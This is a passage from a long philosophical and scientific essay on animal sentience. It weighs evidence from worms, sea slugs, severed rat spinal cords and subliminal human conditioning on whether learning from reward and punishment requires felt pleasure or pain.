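| Preference for painkillers when injured | Not credited |

This is awkward because an earlier review using the same approach helped persuade the British government to protect crabs, lobsters and octopuses. In her 2024 paper, quoted in the forum post *The conscious nematode*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews notes that high confidence in just three markers would count as "substantial evidence" of sentience under that review's rules. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, on her website, she describes three options: accept that worms are conscious, reject the particular markers they meet, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the last and argues that deciding which animals are conscious requires a secure theory of consciousness.

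Part of the difficulty is that the markers are not independent, as Irvine also points out. Suppose someone starts out 5 percent confident that worms are sentient, and each marker is twice as likely in a sentient animal as in an insentient one. Five independent markers would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to about 63 percent. But an animal that moves around, gets hungry and risks injury benefits from detecting harm, combining its senses and setting priorities, whether or not it feels anything. If the markers usually occur together for that reason, all five might only double the odds, raising the probability to just under 10 percent.

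The choice between accepting and rejecting a marker is also less strict than the trilemma implies. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, Andrews herself points out that chatbots' ability to hold a conversation doesn't make conversation worthless as a marker, but does show that other markers are needed. Similarly, if worms make trade-offs without being sentient, trade-offs are a weaker marker of sentience but still have some value.

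Andrews also rejects negative markers, features whose presence would count against consciousness. Having too few neurons, for example, counts against an animal being conscious only if we already know how many it needs. She recommends assuming that all animals are conscious and studying how their experiences differ. This policy may well lead to useful experiments, and it keeps researchers from ignoring animals that might suffer. But it gives no evidence that the worm is conscious, any more than Irvine's assumption gives evidence that it isn't.

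### The case for a conscious worm

Becerra and colleagues make a more direct case. They compare the worm with criteria drawn from several theories of consciousness:

| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct global states | Yes | In sleep, about three-quarters of the neurons active in waking worms fall silent |
| Binding and integration | Yes | Some neurons respond to several kinds of stimulus, and signals from different senses combine |
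| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps | Salt and carbon dioxide can attract or repel a worm depending on its recent experience |
| Body and self | Perhaps | Neurons called AIY receive signals about the worm's own movement |
| Representation of objects | Not known | Any map of the world or the body seems limited |
| Selective attention | Not known | None reported |

Neither of the two clear passes is strong evidence of experience. Global states show that the worm's nervous system can change as a whole, as it must in any animal that sleeps. For integration, Becerra and colleagues also cite a computer model that reduces 277 of the worm's neurons to six groups and has a positive value for integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts do together that they cannot do separately. According to integrated information theory, any system with a positive value has some experience. Simple systems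 with feedback can also have a positive value, so the liberalism objection applies to this standard.

Becerra and colleagues do better in answering arguments that the worm is not conscious. They argue that critics often look for information that is available throughout the brain for planning or report, and that minimal experience may not require this. They also note that supporters of unlimited associative learning (UAL) as a marker of consciousness treat its presence as evidence for consciousness but don't treat its absence as evidence against it.

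However, consciousness without valence would not make premise 2 false, and only one of the six criteria, flexible evaluation, bears directly on valence. The worm's result on that criterion is "perhaps", based on functional valence that changes with experience. Becerra and colleagues also report no evidence of emotional reactions in worms.

A 2023 experiment by Tee and colleagues might count as evidence that worms feel something. Brown and Birch describe how the worms speed up after an electric shock and ignore food for a while. Tee and colleagues interpret this as "a form of emotion, akin to fear". Unlike a simple withdrawal, the response outlasts the shock and affects feeding as well as movement. Conditioned fear in *Aplysia* also combined stronger escape with weaker feeding.

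The experiment is good evidence of a lasting defensive state, but a slow chemical signal could produce such a state without any feeling. Tyramine, one of the worm's chemical signals, can alter its choices over long periods. If "emotion" means only a persistent state that changes several behaviours, the worm may well have one.

### Which trade-offs count?

Brown and Birch want to improve the trade-off test without assuming an answer about the worm. They start by separating motivational trade-offs from other kinds. Some parasitic wasps, for example, balance the value of laying eggs in one patch against the chance of finding a better one. They seem to do this by following an inherited rule that makes them more or less likely to leave depending on how many hosts they have met. The rule evolved to balance the costs and benefits, so the wasp needs no feeling about either patch.

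A trade-off is better evidence of sentience, they argue, if the animal:

- combines good and bad with a representation of things in the world
- draws on several senses or on events at different times
- shows effects on attention and memory
- has a fast, central way of deciding that takes over as the harm becomes more intense

Bumblebees illustrate the first two. Experimenters let them choose between feeders. Some feeders were hotter, at a temperature a person would consider painful, but held sweeter sugar water. When the difference in sweetness was large, most bees chose the hot feeders. They had to decide where to land before feeling the heat or tasting the sugar, so they must have relied on memory. In a follow-up with ten bees, they made similar choices even when the feeders were empty.

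Hermit crabs seem to combine still more information. They consider a shell's size, weight, colour and fit, along with nearby predators and the strength of a rival. Stronger electric shocks make them more likely to abandon a shell, but they tolerate stronger shocks when the shell is better or they smell a predator. Irvine cautions that some early results for shell quality may reflect the position of the wires, which could have delivered stronger shocks in the poorer shells. She finds the crabs' detailed inspection of shells more persuasive than the trade-off.

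According to Brown and Birch, the worm does none of this. Diacetyl attracts it directly, and there is no sign that it represents the food that the smell usually comes from. They conclude that trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of the relevant features, while those in nematodes have "none of them". That is slightly too strong, because hunger and past infections affect the worm's choice. It therefore does combine events at different times, though only by making some neurons more or less sensitive. Bees are still very different, because a bee can choose between two places before it senses what is at either.

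Brown and Birch do not conclude that worms feel nothing. Poor evidence of sentience from one behaviour doesn't rule out better evidence from another, and they mention spatial learning as a possible source. They also list seven mechanisms that could produce trade-offs, four of which involve feeling. Two of the seven differ only in whether the reinforcement that gradually shapes an animal's habits comes from felt pleasure and pain or from an unconscious reward signal. Either could produce a trade-off shaped by learning, so observing such a trade-off cannot settle whether reinforcement requires felt valence.

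### Injury and pain in sea slugs

These arguments about trade-offs transfer poorly to *Aplysia*, because most research relevant to pain in this slug is about injury.

The lasting sensitivity around a slug's wound resembles the tenderness of injured skin in people. Edgar Walters, who has long studied this sensitivity, notes in his 2018 review of nociception in molluscs and arthropods that many of the molecules involved also contribute to pain in mammals. He treats this overlap as a clue to how pain-related processes evolved. As with dopamine and reward, shared molecules suggest common ancestry but are only weak evidence of feeling.

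Robyn Crook, Walters and their colleagues studied the benefit of such sensitization in squid, which are relatives of the slug. They gave some squid a minor arm injury and exposed them to predatory fish. Injured squid were more likely to survive if they had become sensitized than if an anaesthetic given at the time of injury had prevented sensitization. The experiment shows why evolution would preserve sensitization. It also weakens the case that sensitization indicates pain, because heightened alertness would protect an injured squid or slug whether or not the injury hurt.

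Key and Brown (2018), in *Designing Brains for Pain*, argue that molluscs cannot feel pain. They hold that awareness requires an observer network, a set of neurons that monitors how another part of the brain processes a sensation and predicts what that processing will do next. By analogy, a program that could predict the result of a chess match from its opening moves would have some implicit knowledge of the players' strategies, while one that only reported the result would not. Key and Brown find suitable connections in the human cortex but not in molluscs.

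Key and Brown's main evidence comes from old experiments in which blinded octopuses learned by touch to reject an object that brought an electric shock. After surgeons removed a region called the inferior frontal system, octopuses no longer learned to let go. A shock still made them swim rapidly away, but they dragged the object along. Key and Brown conclude that pain does not drive this learning, since the reaction that supposedly showed pain remained after the learning was lost.

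If the escape response does show pain, the experiment shows that pain is not enough for learning without this brain region. But pain might still be necessary, and the missing region might normally link it to the object that caused it. A person with a damaged memory might likewise feel a burn but fail to learn which pan caused it. The octopus results do show that an animal can try to escape something without learning to avoid it, so neither escape nor avoidance learning is a simple measure of how much an animal feels.

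Key and Brown also give little detail when they extend their argument from octopuses to *Aplysia*. They compare one part of the octopus's learning circuit with the circuit for conditioned withdrawal in *Aplysia*, and say that it looks unlike the widespread networks associated with pain in vertebrates. They deliberately limit their detailed discussion to a few species of cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses and squid. If they are right that even an octopus lacks an observer network, *Aplysia*, with far fewer neurons, probably lacks one too. But that conclusion depends on their controversial theory of awareness. Irvine reports that few researchers accept the related claim that consciousness requires a cortex.

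### Does a complete mechanism leave feeling nothing to do?

Zalucki and colleagues end with a more general challenge. Once a circuit explains a behaviour, they ask whether feeling has been "explained or explained away". In its strongest form, the argument would run:

1. A complete account of the worm's neurons and molecules explains its trade-offs without mentioning feeling.
2. If such an account explains a behaviour without mentioning feeling, feeling does nothing to produce the behaviour.
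3. So feeling does nothing to produce the worm's trade-offs.

No such account exists yet for the whole worm. If biologists completed one, the same argument would apply to any mammal whose brain they had mapped as thoroughly. Zalucki and colleagues accept part of this. A mouse's empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which activates AGRP neurons in the brain, and these make the mouse look for food. The researchers expect that further details about the cortex will only strengthen the view that circuits, rather than the feeling of hunger, explain why the mouse eats.

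The same argument applies to a person with toothache. A complete map of their brain would explain, using only neurons and molecules, why they say the tooth hurts and why they go to the dentist. The second premise would then imply that the pain played no part in either. That is hard to believe, and if it were true, we would lose the usual reason for trusting what people say about their feelings.

The second premise fails if feeling is something the neurons do. Someone could use the position and speed of every car on a road to explain why a driver arrived late without mentioning a traffic jam, but the jam was still real and still delayed the driver. The pain of toothache may be related to neurons in a similar way. A description of the worm's neurons can therefore leave out feeling without ruling it out, though this doesn't show that those neurons produce a feeling.

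Even if true, the conclusion would not establish premise 2. Some philosophers think that feelings exist but have no effects. On that view, a worm's hunger could feel bad without the feeling affecting what the worm does. To conclude that the worm feels nothing, we would also need a reason to rule out feelings that have no effects.

A weaker version of the argument is sound. Once biologists know how the ASH and RIM neurons produce a trade-off, observing the trade-off again adds no evidence of feeling. Whether it is evidence at all then depends on whether activity in such circuits is ever felt. Björn Brembs, who earlier studied reward learning in *Aplysia*, writes in a commentary on Birch's criteria for sentience that the worm's choice between hunger and the risk of drying out "reduces to a single inhibitory synapse" once the circuit is known. He gives a similar example from courting fruit flies,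 in which rising dopamine gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats. He warns that researchers could dismiss every behavioural criterion in this way as they discover the circuits behind it.

Zalucki and colleagues avoid the most extreme conclusion by adding a condition. They say that we cannot assume a role for feeling if we understand the circuit and also know that it works below the threshold of consciousness. Their argument depends almost entirely on the second condition, which their comparison with the spinal cord and the retina is too weak to establish. A complete map would help only by showing whether the worm has the features that feeling requires, and we would first need to know what those features are.

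Simplicity matters for the same reason. A small nervous system has less room for a spatial model, an observer network or the extensive feedback that some theories require. Suppose a reader gives 70 percent of their confidence to theories that imply the worm is not sentient and 10 percent to theories that imply it is, and is evenly divided about the worm on the remaining 20 percent. The reader should then put the probability that the worm is sentient at 20 percent, and the probability of premise 2 at 80 percent. Someone more sympathetic to integrated information theory, or to Berg's claim that learning is feeling, would give premise 2 a much lower probability.

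The argument from simplicity is weaker for *Aplysia*, because it has more than 60 times as many neurons as the worm and most of the slug's connections are still unmapped. The best-known path in its withdrawal reflex, a single synapse between a touch neuron and a motor neuron, is even simpler than the worm's octanol circuit, but it is a tiny part of the slug's nervous system.

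## Can people and other mammals be reinforced without feeling anything?

People can report how a shock felt, which worms and sea slugs cannot, so an experimenter can measure reinforcement and reported feeling separately and look for one without the other. If a consequence changed someone's behaviour without feeling good or bad to them, reinforcement would not require felt valence, and the argument for that conclusion would no longer need a premise about worms.

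Many experiments on unconscious learning seem to show people being reinforced without feeling anything, but people can be unaware of different things. Suppose pressing a button wins money whenever a certain symbol has flashed on a screen, and a player gradually learns when to press. The player may not have consciously seen the symbol, may not have noticed the money, or may have noticed both and felt no pleasure. Only the absence of pleasure bears directly on felt valence, because someone who wins a pound without knowing why can still enjoy winning it.

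### Learning in a severed spinal cord

A rat's spinal cord can still learn after surgeons have separated it from the brain. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews about fifty years of this research, much of it on rats whose spinal cords were cut in the upper back. The lower cord still receives signals from the hind legs and tail and controls their muscles, but those signals cannot reach the brain.

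In one classical conditioning experiment, the CS was a weak current to a nerve in the leg, and the US was a stronger current to another nerve, which made the leg flex. After training, the weak current produced a stronger flexion than in rats that had received the two currents separately. The cord did not learn if the strong current came first, and the learned response faded when the weak current came alone. In another experiment, after 30 pairings of a leg current with a tail shock, the leg current suppressed the tail's withdrawal from heat. Schukraft cites similar conditioning that Allen and colleagues reported in 2009, and adds that intact rats seem to respond more strongly.

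The spinal cord can also learn from the consequences of a movement. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the usual apparatus. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg hangs down, the electrode touches salt water and completes a circuit, which shocks a leg muscle and makes the leg flex. Lifting the paw breaks the circuit and ends the shock. A yoked rat receives the same shocks at the same times, regardless of its own leg's position.

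Over 30 minutes, the rats that controlled the shock held the leg up longer and longer. The yoked rats' legs jerked at each shock but did not stay up longer. When the experimenters later made the shock depend on leg position for every rat, the first group relearned faster than rats that had never received shocks, while the yoked rats failed to learn. Six minutes of uncontrollable shock was enough to block learning a day later. In an intact animal, researchers might call this learned helplessness, a term that suggests despair.

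This counts as operant conditioning under the definition used here, because a movement's consequence changes how long the rat keeps making it. But the shock already triggers that movement, and training only prolongs it. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the evidence on pain in fish, quote Grau's group as finding no evidence that a spinal cord can learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever. Even decerebrate rats, which have lost the cerebrum but keep the brainstem, could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water, although rats that had lost only the cortex could.

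Some learning theorists deny that the spinal cord forms associations and say that training only adjusts existing reflexes. Grau and colleagues reply that standard examples of associative learning also build on existing connections. When a rabbit learns to blink at a tone, the tone probably already had a weak connection to the blink circuit. The dispute matters little here, because on either view a consequence changes the later response.

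Part of the memory is stored outside the spinal cord. After training, the leg stayed up even when experimenters numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the muscle or removed the section of cord needed for learning. Training had apparently strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle. So even if the cord felt something during training, no feeling in the cord was keeping the leg up afterwards.

People with a complete spinal cord injury at this level lose sensation below the waist, which is good evidence that they feel nothing when a leg withdraws. It is weaker evidence that the severed cord itself doesn't feel the shocks, because reports come from the brain, and a feeling confined to the cord would never reach it. Such a feeling seems very unlikely, but ruling it out requires a view about which nervous tissue can feel, and the dispute about worms depends on the same question.

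### Learning from cues that people cannot see

Experimenters can flash an image between two patterns, called masks, so that a person sees only the patterns. Mason and Lavery describe experiments in which people learned to associate a masked image with a shock. People with blindsight, who have a damaged visual cortex but can respond to objects they say they cannot see, also learned to associate an image with a shock.

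However, unawareness is difficult to establish. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* reports that six of ten supposedly unaware participants in an earlier experiment had some knowledge of the link between image and shock. All ten could also feel the shocks, whether or not they knew of the link.

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known experiment on operant learning, reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. They scanned the brains of 20 people playing for money. On each trial, a symbol appeared between masks for 33 or 50 milliseconds. The player then made either a safe response, which won nothing, or a risky one, which won £1, lost £1 or had no effect, depending on the symbol. When asked whether two masked symbols were the same or different, the players were right 48 percent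 of the time, no better than guessing.

They nevertheless learned something about when to take the risk, and by the end they responded correctly on 63 percent of trials. If each of the three symbols appeared in a third of a session's 120 trials, a player who guessed would win £20 and lose £20 on average. On that assumption, these players won £24.30 and lost £16.80, a profit of £7.50. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain important for reward, rose and fell with the predictions and prediction errors of a simple reinforcement-learning program. When the players saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred those that had predicted a win.

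Later attempts to find this kind of learning have mostly failed. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) found evidence against it in two experiments, one of which used a primary reward (one that people don't have to learn to value, unlike money). In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020) preregistered a replication of the original design. FORRT's catalogue entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* lists the result, published in 2023, as a failed replication.

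Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, compared masked and visible symbols in the same people. Their score, d′, is zero when someone responds to the good and bad symbols alike. It averaged 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. People who had learned with visible symbols also stopped responding correctly once masks hid the symbols. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, gave 75 people hundreds of training trials with visible symbols and found that masked versions did not trigger even habitual responses.

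Some results still support unconscious learning. *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* reports that people learned from masked arrows, but not when a flash elsewhere on the screen drew their attention away. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* reports that a similar task with masked Japanese characters produced lasting preferences.

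Some of the positive findings may be statistical artifacts. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns against selecting participants or trials that showed no sign of awareness after an experiment is over. Tests of awareness are imperfect, so some people who saw something score at chance by bad luck, and their learning then looks unconscious. Skora, Scott and Jocham also excluded participants and trials that showed awareness. Doing so would have made unconscious learning easier to find, but they found none.

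The failures suggest that people need to see a cue to learn when to act on it. They do not show that people need to enjoy the reward, because the players saw their wins and losses whether or not they saw the symbols. Masking also weakens the signal that reaches the rest of the brain, so learning may have failed because the signal was faint, not because the players were unaware of the symbols. Nor do these results suggest that *Aplysia* must be conscious to learn from the consequences of biting, since the slug had no cue to identify in the nerve-stimulation experiment.

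### Learning from outcomes that people do not notice

A better test would hide the reward or punishment itself. Mason and Lavery describe one such attempt, in which people learned which of two buttons to press from masked images of money. However, the participants showed some awareness of the images, so the masking seems to have failed. In other experiments, people gripped a handle harder when a masked image showed a larger sum at stake. Those images affected effort in a task the experimenters had already explained, and the participants may not have learned anything from them.

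The evidence from monkeys is cleaner. Monkeys left partly blind by damage to the visual cortex learned to look in a particular direction when the reward was an image shown in the blind part of their visual field. The image worked as a reward because it had previously come with juice, which the monkeys could taste. So an unseen event can reinforce an action, at least if it has already been paired with something the animal may enjoy.

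Animals can also learn to avoid a flavour when experimenters make them ill under anaesthetic. The animal is presumably unconscious when the illness begins, but it might still feel sick when it wakes up, and that feeling could cause the learning.

In a human experiment, volunteers controlled the temperature of a device that heated part of the hand and thought that their task was to keep it steady, but certain responses caused a potentially painful increase in heat. Their behaviour changed whether or not they could say what the consequence was. However, volunteers who could not identify the consequence may still have found the heat unpleasant, without realising that it depended on their own responses.

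In the closest case to reinforcement without felt valence, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for morphine doses so small that they said they could not feel them. This is apparently the same experiment that Schroeder uses to separate reward from pleasure. The participants reported on the drug's effect itself, so the finding bears on feeling more directly than the masked symbols do. However, Mason and Lavery class the lever-pressing as an instructed task, so the tiny doses may have sustained the behaviour without having taught it. The participants also had a long history with larger doses, which they presumably did feel.

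Mason and Lavery propose a stricter experiment. Participants would get a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One control would deliver a hidden reward, such as a masked smiling face or an imperceptible dose of a rewarding drug. Another would deliver a hidden punishment, and the third would do nothing. If participants came to prefer the rewarding control, they would have learned a new action from an outcome they had not noticed. The experimenters would still need to ask about mood, because a face that participants don't consciously see might make them feel slightly better.

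### "Wanting" and "liking"

A theory by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains how someone can work for a drug without enjoying it. He separates "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cue on behaviour, from "liking", the brain's positive reaction to the reward itself. He puts both terms in quotation marks because he thinks either process can occur without conscious desire or pleasure. In the 1990s, he and Terry Robinson reported that rats depleted of nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still made their usual facial movements when they tasted sugar. Dopamine therefore seemed necessary for "wanting" but not for "liking".

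Zhang and Winkielman (2026) point out in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* that drug cues can attract an addict without giving any pleasure. This shows that pleasure need not accompany the action, but not that the cue could have become attractive without it, since the drug may have felt very good when the addiction began. Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking therefore makes unfelt reinforcement more plausible without demonstrating it.

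Unfelt "liking" would be more relevant, because it could have the effects usually attributed to pleasure. Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger looked for it in two experiments published in 2005, which the philosopher Jeremy Pober describes in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*. They showed people masked happy or angry faces, and the participants reported no significant change in mood. In the first experiment, thirsty people then poured themselves more of a fruit drink than a control group if the faces had been happy, and less if the faces had been angry. In the second, people took a sip, and those who had been shown happy faces rated the drink as tastier and worth more money.

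*Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* reports a similar pattern in a later study. Emotional faces and pictures shifted people's consumption in the expected direction, while emotional words tended to have the opposite effect. The results did not differ significantly between subliminal faces and faces that were just unobtrusive.

Winkielman now allows for another interpretation of the 2005 result. The faces may have changed how good the drink consciously seemed, without producing a separate mood that people could report. In that case, participants had a pleasant experience but attributed it to the drink, so asking about their mood would have missed it. Zhang and Winkielman leave open whether this happened or the effect was wholly unconscious.

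They also cite an experiment in which direct electrical stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, raised heart rate, breathing and skin conductance in eight people, only one of whom reported fear. This is better evidence that a bodily reaction typical of fear can occur without the feeling of fear.

None of these experiments tested reinforcement. The faces came before the drink and were not a consequence of anything the participants did, and nobody checked whether the faces changed later behaviour. Even if the positive reaction was entirely unfelt, a further experiment would have to show that such a reaction can produce learning.

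### Using unfeeling systems to disqualify markers

Mason and Lavery use this kind of evidence to test supposed markers of sentience. They collect responses from "S.P.U.D. subjects", four groups that they take to lack the relevant experience: spinal cords, plants and protozoa, unaware people, and decerebrate mammals and birds. If any of these subjects can produce a response, the response does not require sentience, so finding it in a fish is little evidence that the fish feels pain.

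Irvine used the worm in the same way, by assuming that it feels no pain. Mason and Lavery's cases vary more, and each needs a separate assumption:

| Case | What it can learn | Reason to think it feels nothing | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism | To jerk backward at a vibration that came with a shock | It has no nervous system | On Berg's view, learning itself may be enough |
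| Rat's severed spinal cord | To hold up a leg when lowering it brings a shock | Sensation depends on signals reaching the brain | Only the brain can report |
| Decerebrate pigeon | To peck a key when a light signals food | Birds and mammals seem to need the cerebrum for experience | The brainstem remains, and some feelings may arise there |
| Person shown a masked image | To expect a shock after the image | The person reports seeing nothing | The person is awake and feels the shock |

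The method excludes many behaviours as evidence of feeling, including withdrawal from harm, responses that vary with hunger or painkillers, classical conditioning and simple learning from consequences. This rules out most of the behaviour that might suggest feeling in *C. elegans*. Decerebrate rats even turn to lick or bite an injured spot. But they go straight back to grooming when the harmful stimulus stops, whereas an intact rat may keep licking the wound and avoid the experimenter.

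Masked images are the weakest evidence for reinforcement without feeling. Mason and Lavery argue that seeing is a separate form of consciousness from feeling pain, and that only experiments on awareness of the reward or punishment can show whether learning needs felt valence. By that standard, learning from an unseen image shows that conditioning can happen without conscious sight of the cue, but not whether it can happen without pain or pleasure.

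The other cases depend on assumptions about which systems can feel. Mason and Lavery acknowledge this, and that the absence of sentience is nearly as hard to establish as its presence. But their assumptions are more widely shared than Irvine's about the worm, and research guidelines already treat decerebrate mammals as unable to feel pain. The method is therefore useful against someone who agrees that those systems feel nothing but treats conditioning as a sign of feeling. It would not persuade Berg, who would count learning in any of these systems as evidence of feeling.

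The method also cannot show that an intact animal feels nothing when it makes the same response. A rat's leg can withdraw from a shock even after the spinal cord has been cut off from the brain, but an intact rat may feel pain when it withdraws its leg.

### Did feeling or reward learning come first?

The philosopher Walter Veit gives a reason to expect that evaluation is felt even in simple animals. In *Towards a Comparative Study of Animal Consciousness* (2022), he argues that consciousness began with bare feelings of good and bad during the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and that conscious sight and smell came later. Animals had just evolved bodies that could do many different things, so they needed an efficient way to choose among actions. In his view, feeling provided it, much as Cabanac thought pleasure did for his rats.

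Veit thinks *Aplysia* may still have this minimal kind of experience. Its soft body is easily injured but heals well, so a lasting negative state after injury could protect it while it recovers. He cites the conditioned fear experiment as evidence of such states, but he does not claim that slugs must be conscious. As with the injured squid, though, such a state could protect the slug whether or not the slug feels it. Pober raises a similar doubt about Veit's whole account.

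Pober grants that early animals needed a common scale for comparing options, but he argues that two unfelt systems could have provided one. The first is unconscious "liking". If it has the same function as pleasure and uses fewer resources, natural selection should have favoured it. This argument assumes that feeling is an addition to evaluation that takes extra resources. If feeling is what a certain kind of evaluation is like for the animal, there was no unfelt, less demanding version of that evaluation for natural selection to favour.

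Pober's second candidate is a reward-learning system, which stores the values of things and updates them through prediction errors. He argues that it probably came before feeling, because a feeling exists only while it lasts:

1. An animal benefits from evaluating things only if it can use past evaluations to guide what it does next.
2. A feeling cannot store an evaluation for later use.
3. So the first useful common scale needed something other than feeling, namely a store of values.

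For example, an animal whose discomfort led it to food yesterday gains little from that today unless it has stored a record of which movement worked. The argument shows that feeling alone would not have been enough, but not that storage came first. The two could have evolved together, with feeling providing the evaluations that were stored. An animal could also benefit from an evaluation it never stores if that evaluation makes it move away from harm at once.

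Pober argues that a reward system could exist before pleasure, because Berridge's work shows reward processing without felt pleasure and the reward system may take its input from unconscious "liking". Pober offers this as a reply to the objection that a reward must be something pleasant. The reply relies partly on the 2005 drink experiments, which Winkielman now thinks may have involved a conscious change in how good the drink seemed.

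Pober is more convincing when he says that Veit must explain what an animal gains from *feeling* its evaluations. Even Cyberslug has a common scale, so the need for such a scale gives little reason to think that the first animals to have one were sentient.

### The argument without the worm

The original argument can use the severed cord instead of the worm. The argument is then that the cord learns by reinforcement but feels nothing, so reinforcement does not require felt valence. This version still assumes that something feels nothing, but most readers will accept that more easily about the cord than about the worm. Someone might doubt that the worm feels nothing because of how well it combines its senses or directs its whole body, but there is less reason for such doubts about a short length of cord that controls a rat's hindquarters.

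Berg's theory limits how confident we can be that the cord feels nothing, just as it does for the worm. A reader who gives the theory a 10 percent chance, and is 98 percent sure that the cord feels nothing if the theory is false, should be about 88 percent confident overall (0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88). Adding decerebrate rats and single-celled organisms as examples would not remove this limit, because they feel too if Berg is right.

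The human experiments could have avoided this limit only if people's reports settled what they feel. Even then, a defender of Berg could say that some part of the brain has a feeling the person cannot report. The experiments also have simpler flaws. The masked-symbol experiments measured learning but let people see what they had won, and the drink experiments asked about feelings but did not test learning. The morphine experiment comes closest to covering both learning and feelings, but its participants already knew the drug.

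Evidence from mammals, mostly from studies of the spinal cord, therefore gives fairly strong support to the claim that simple reinforcement can happen without felt valence. This evidence covers the strengthening or suppression of responses that an animal already makes. A rat that learns to hold up a leg without feeling anything might still need to feel pleasure or pain to learn an action it has never tried before.

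## Is there a richer kind of learning that does require feeling?

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka accept that simple conditioning may occur in an animal that feels nothing, but they propose that a more open-ended kind of learning, unlimited associative learning (UAL), shows that an animal is conscious. A rat's severed spinal cord illustrates the difference, because it can learn to keep a leg raised but presumably can't learn what a particular flower looks like.

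Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, set three conditions for it:

- The animal can learn about a compound stimulus or action as a whole. It might learn that a certain colour, shape and smell together mean food, and not respond to the colour, shape or smell alone.
- The stimulus or action can be novel. A blue flower with yellow spots, for example, triggers no reflex and has no earlier link with reward or punishment. A novel action might be pressing a button, turning a dial and then jumping.
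- What the animal has learned can reinforce further learning, which is second-order conditioning. A bee that knows the blue flower means nectar could learn to follow a scent that leads to the flower, even if nectar never comes straight after the scent.

The learning is "unlimited" because no animal could work through all the possibilities in a lifetime. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten smells are 30 features, but they make 1,000 combinations. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, add two abilities: trace conditioning, which is learning across a gap between the cue and the outcome, and quickly revising the value of a stimulus or action when circumstances change.

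All of these writers are looking for a sign of consciousness in general, which includes seeing red as well as feeling pain, and they use "sentience" in the same wide sense. Inferring felt valence from consciousness requires a further premise. Bronfman and colleagues offer one by holding that every conscious state has a value for the animal, but they define "value" by how a signal changes behaviour, which is functional valence. Someone could accept UAL as a sign of experience and still ask whether the experience feels good or bad.

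### Why this learning might need consciousness

The reasoning copies a method from research on the origin of life. The chemist Tibor Gánti listed features that together are enough for something to count as alive, such as metabolism and a boundary, and then looked for a single ability that requires them all. He chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to pass on an open-ended range of variations. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, give UAL the same role. Their list for consciousness has eight features:

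- perceiving objects as wholes with distinguishable parts
- giving things different values in different conditions
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- holding information over time
- flexible control of action
- telling oneself apart from the world
- sharing information among perception, memory, evaluation and action

The argument is then:

1. A living animal with all eight features is conscious.
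2. An animal capable of UAL must have all eight.
3. So an animal capable of UAL is conscious.

The second premise has some intuitive support. To learn about a combination, an animal has to put the parts together. To value something its ancestors never encountered, it needs a way to assign value that evolution did not fix in advance. And to learn from its own actions, it must distinguish what it caused from what would have happened anyway.

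But each feature comes in weaker and stronger versions, and Birch and colleagues say that UAL needs "some basic form" of each. If a basic form of sharing information means only that several signals meet in one place, UAL surely requires it, but so do many reflexes, and the first premise becomes hard to believe. If it means broadcasting information across a whole brain, the first premise is more plausible, but it is unclear whether an animal needs this to learn about a spotted flower. The argument works only if the same version of each feature makes both premises true.

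In their 2025 statement, Jablonka and Ginsburg go beyond proposing a marker and say that the processes behind the eight features *constitute* minimal experience, though they grant that "some gap" remains between experience itself and any description of behaviour and brain activity. They also say that consciousness gave animals the new goals of satisfying felt needs and seeking whatever predicts that satisfaction. In their account, consciousness first appeared in vertebrates and arthropods during the Cambrian, and about 250 million years later in the group that includes octopuses and squid.

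When UAL is used as a marker of consciousness, its absence does not count against an animal being conscious. On this view, human babies are conscious before they can show UAL because they are born with the kind of brain that evolved to support it. But the theory also makes stronger claims about evolution. Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that no animal felt anything before UAL evolved, and Bronfman and colleagues argue that sentience would not last in a lineage without it. If they are right, and the ancestors of the worm and the slug never had UAL, then neither animal feels anything. Premise 2 of the original argument would then follow, but it would depend on the whole theory, and finding UAL in bees or rats would do little to support it.

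### Responding to A or B but not to both

Some compound learning is just addition. Bronfman and colleagues describe two stimuli, A and B, that each bring something bad alone and something good together. An animal could learn to approach only the pair without treating it as a whole. Suppose each stimulus has a strength of 0.6, and the animal approaches when the total reaches 1. Either stimulus alone falls short, but together they total 1.2.

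The reverse task is harder. Suppose A or B alone brings food, but the two together bring nothing. The animal should respond to either one but not to both, which computer scientists call the exclusive-or problem. A Rescorla-Wagner learner that treats A and B as its only cues fails however long it trains, because it adds their strengths. Each stimulus needs a strength of at least 1 to produce a response alone, so the pair totals at least 2, which also produces a response.

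A network can solve the problem with two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. The first switches on when at least one stimulus is present, and the second only when both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and responds if the result is 1:

| Stimuli present | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
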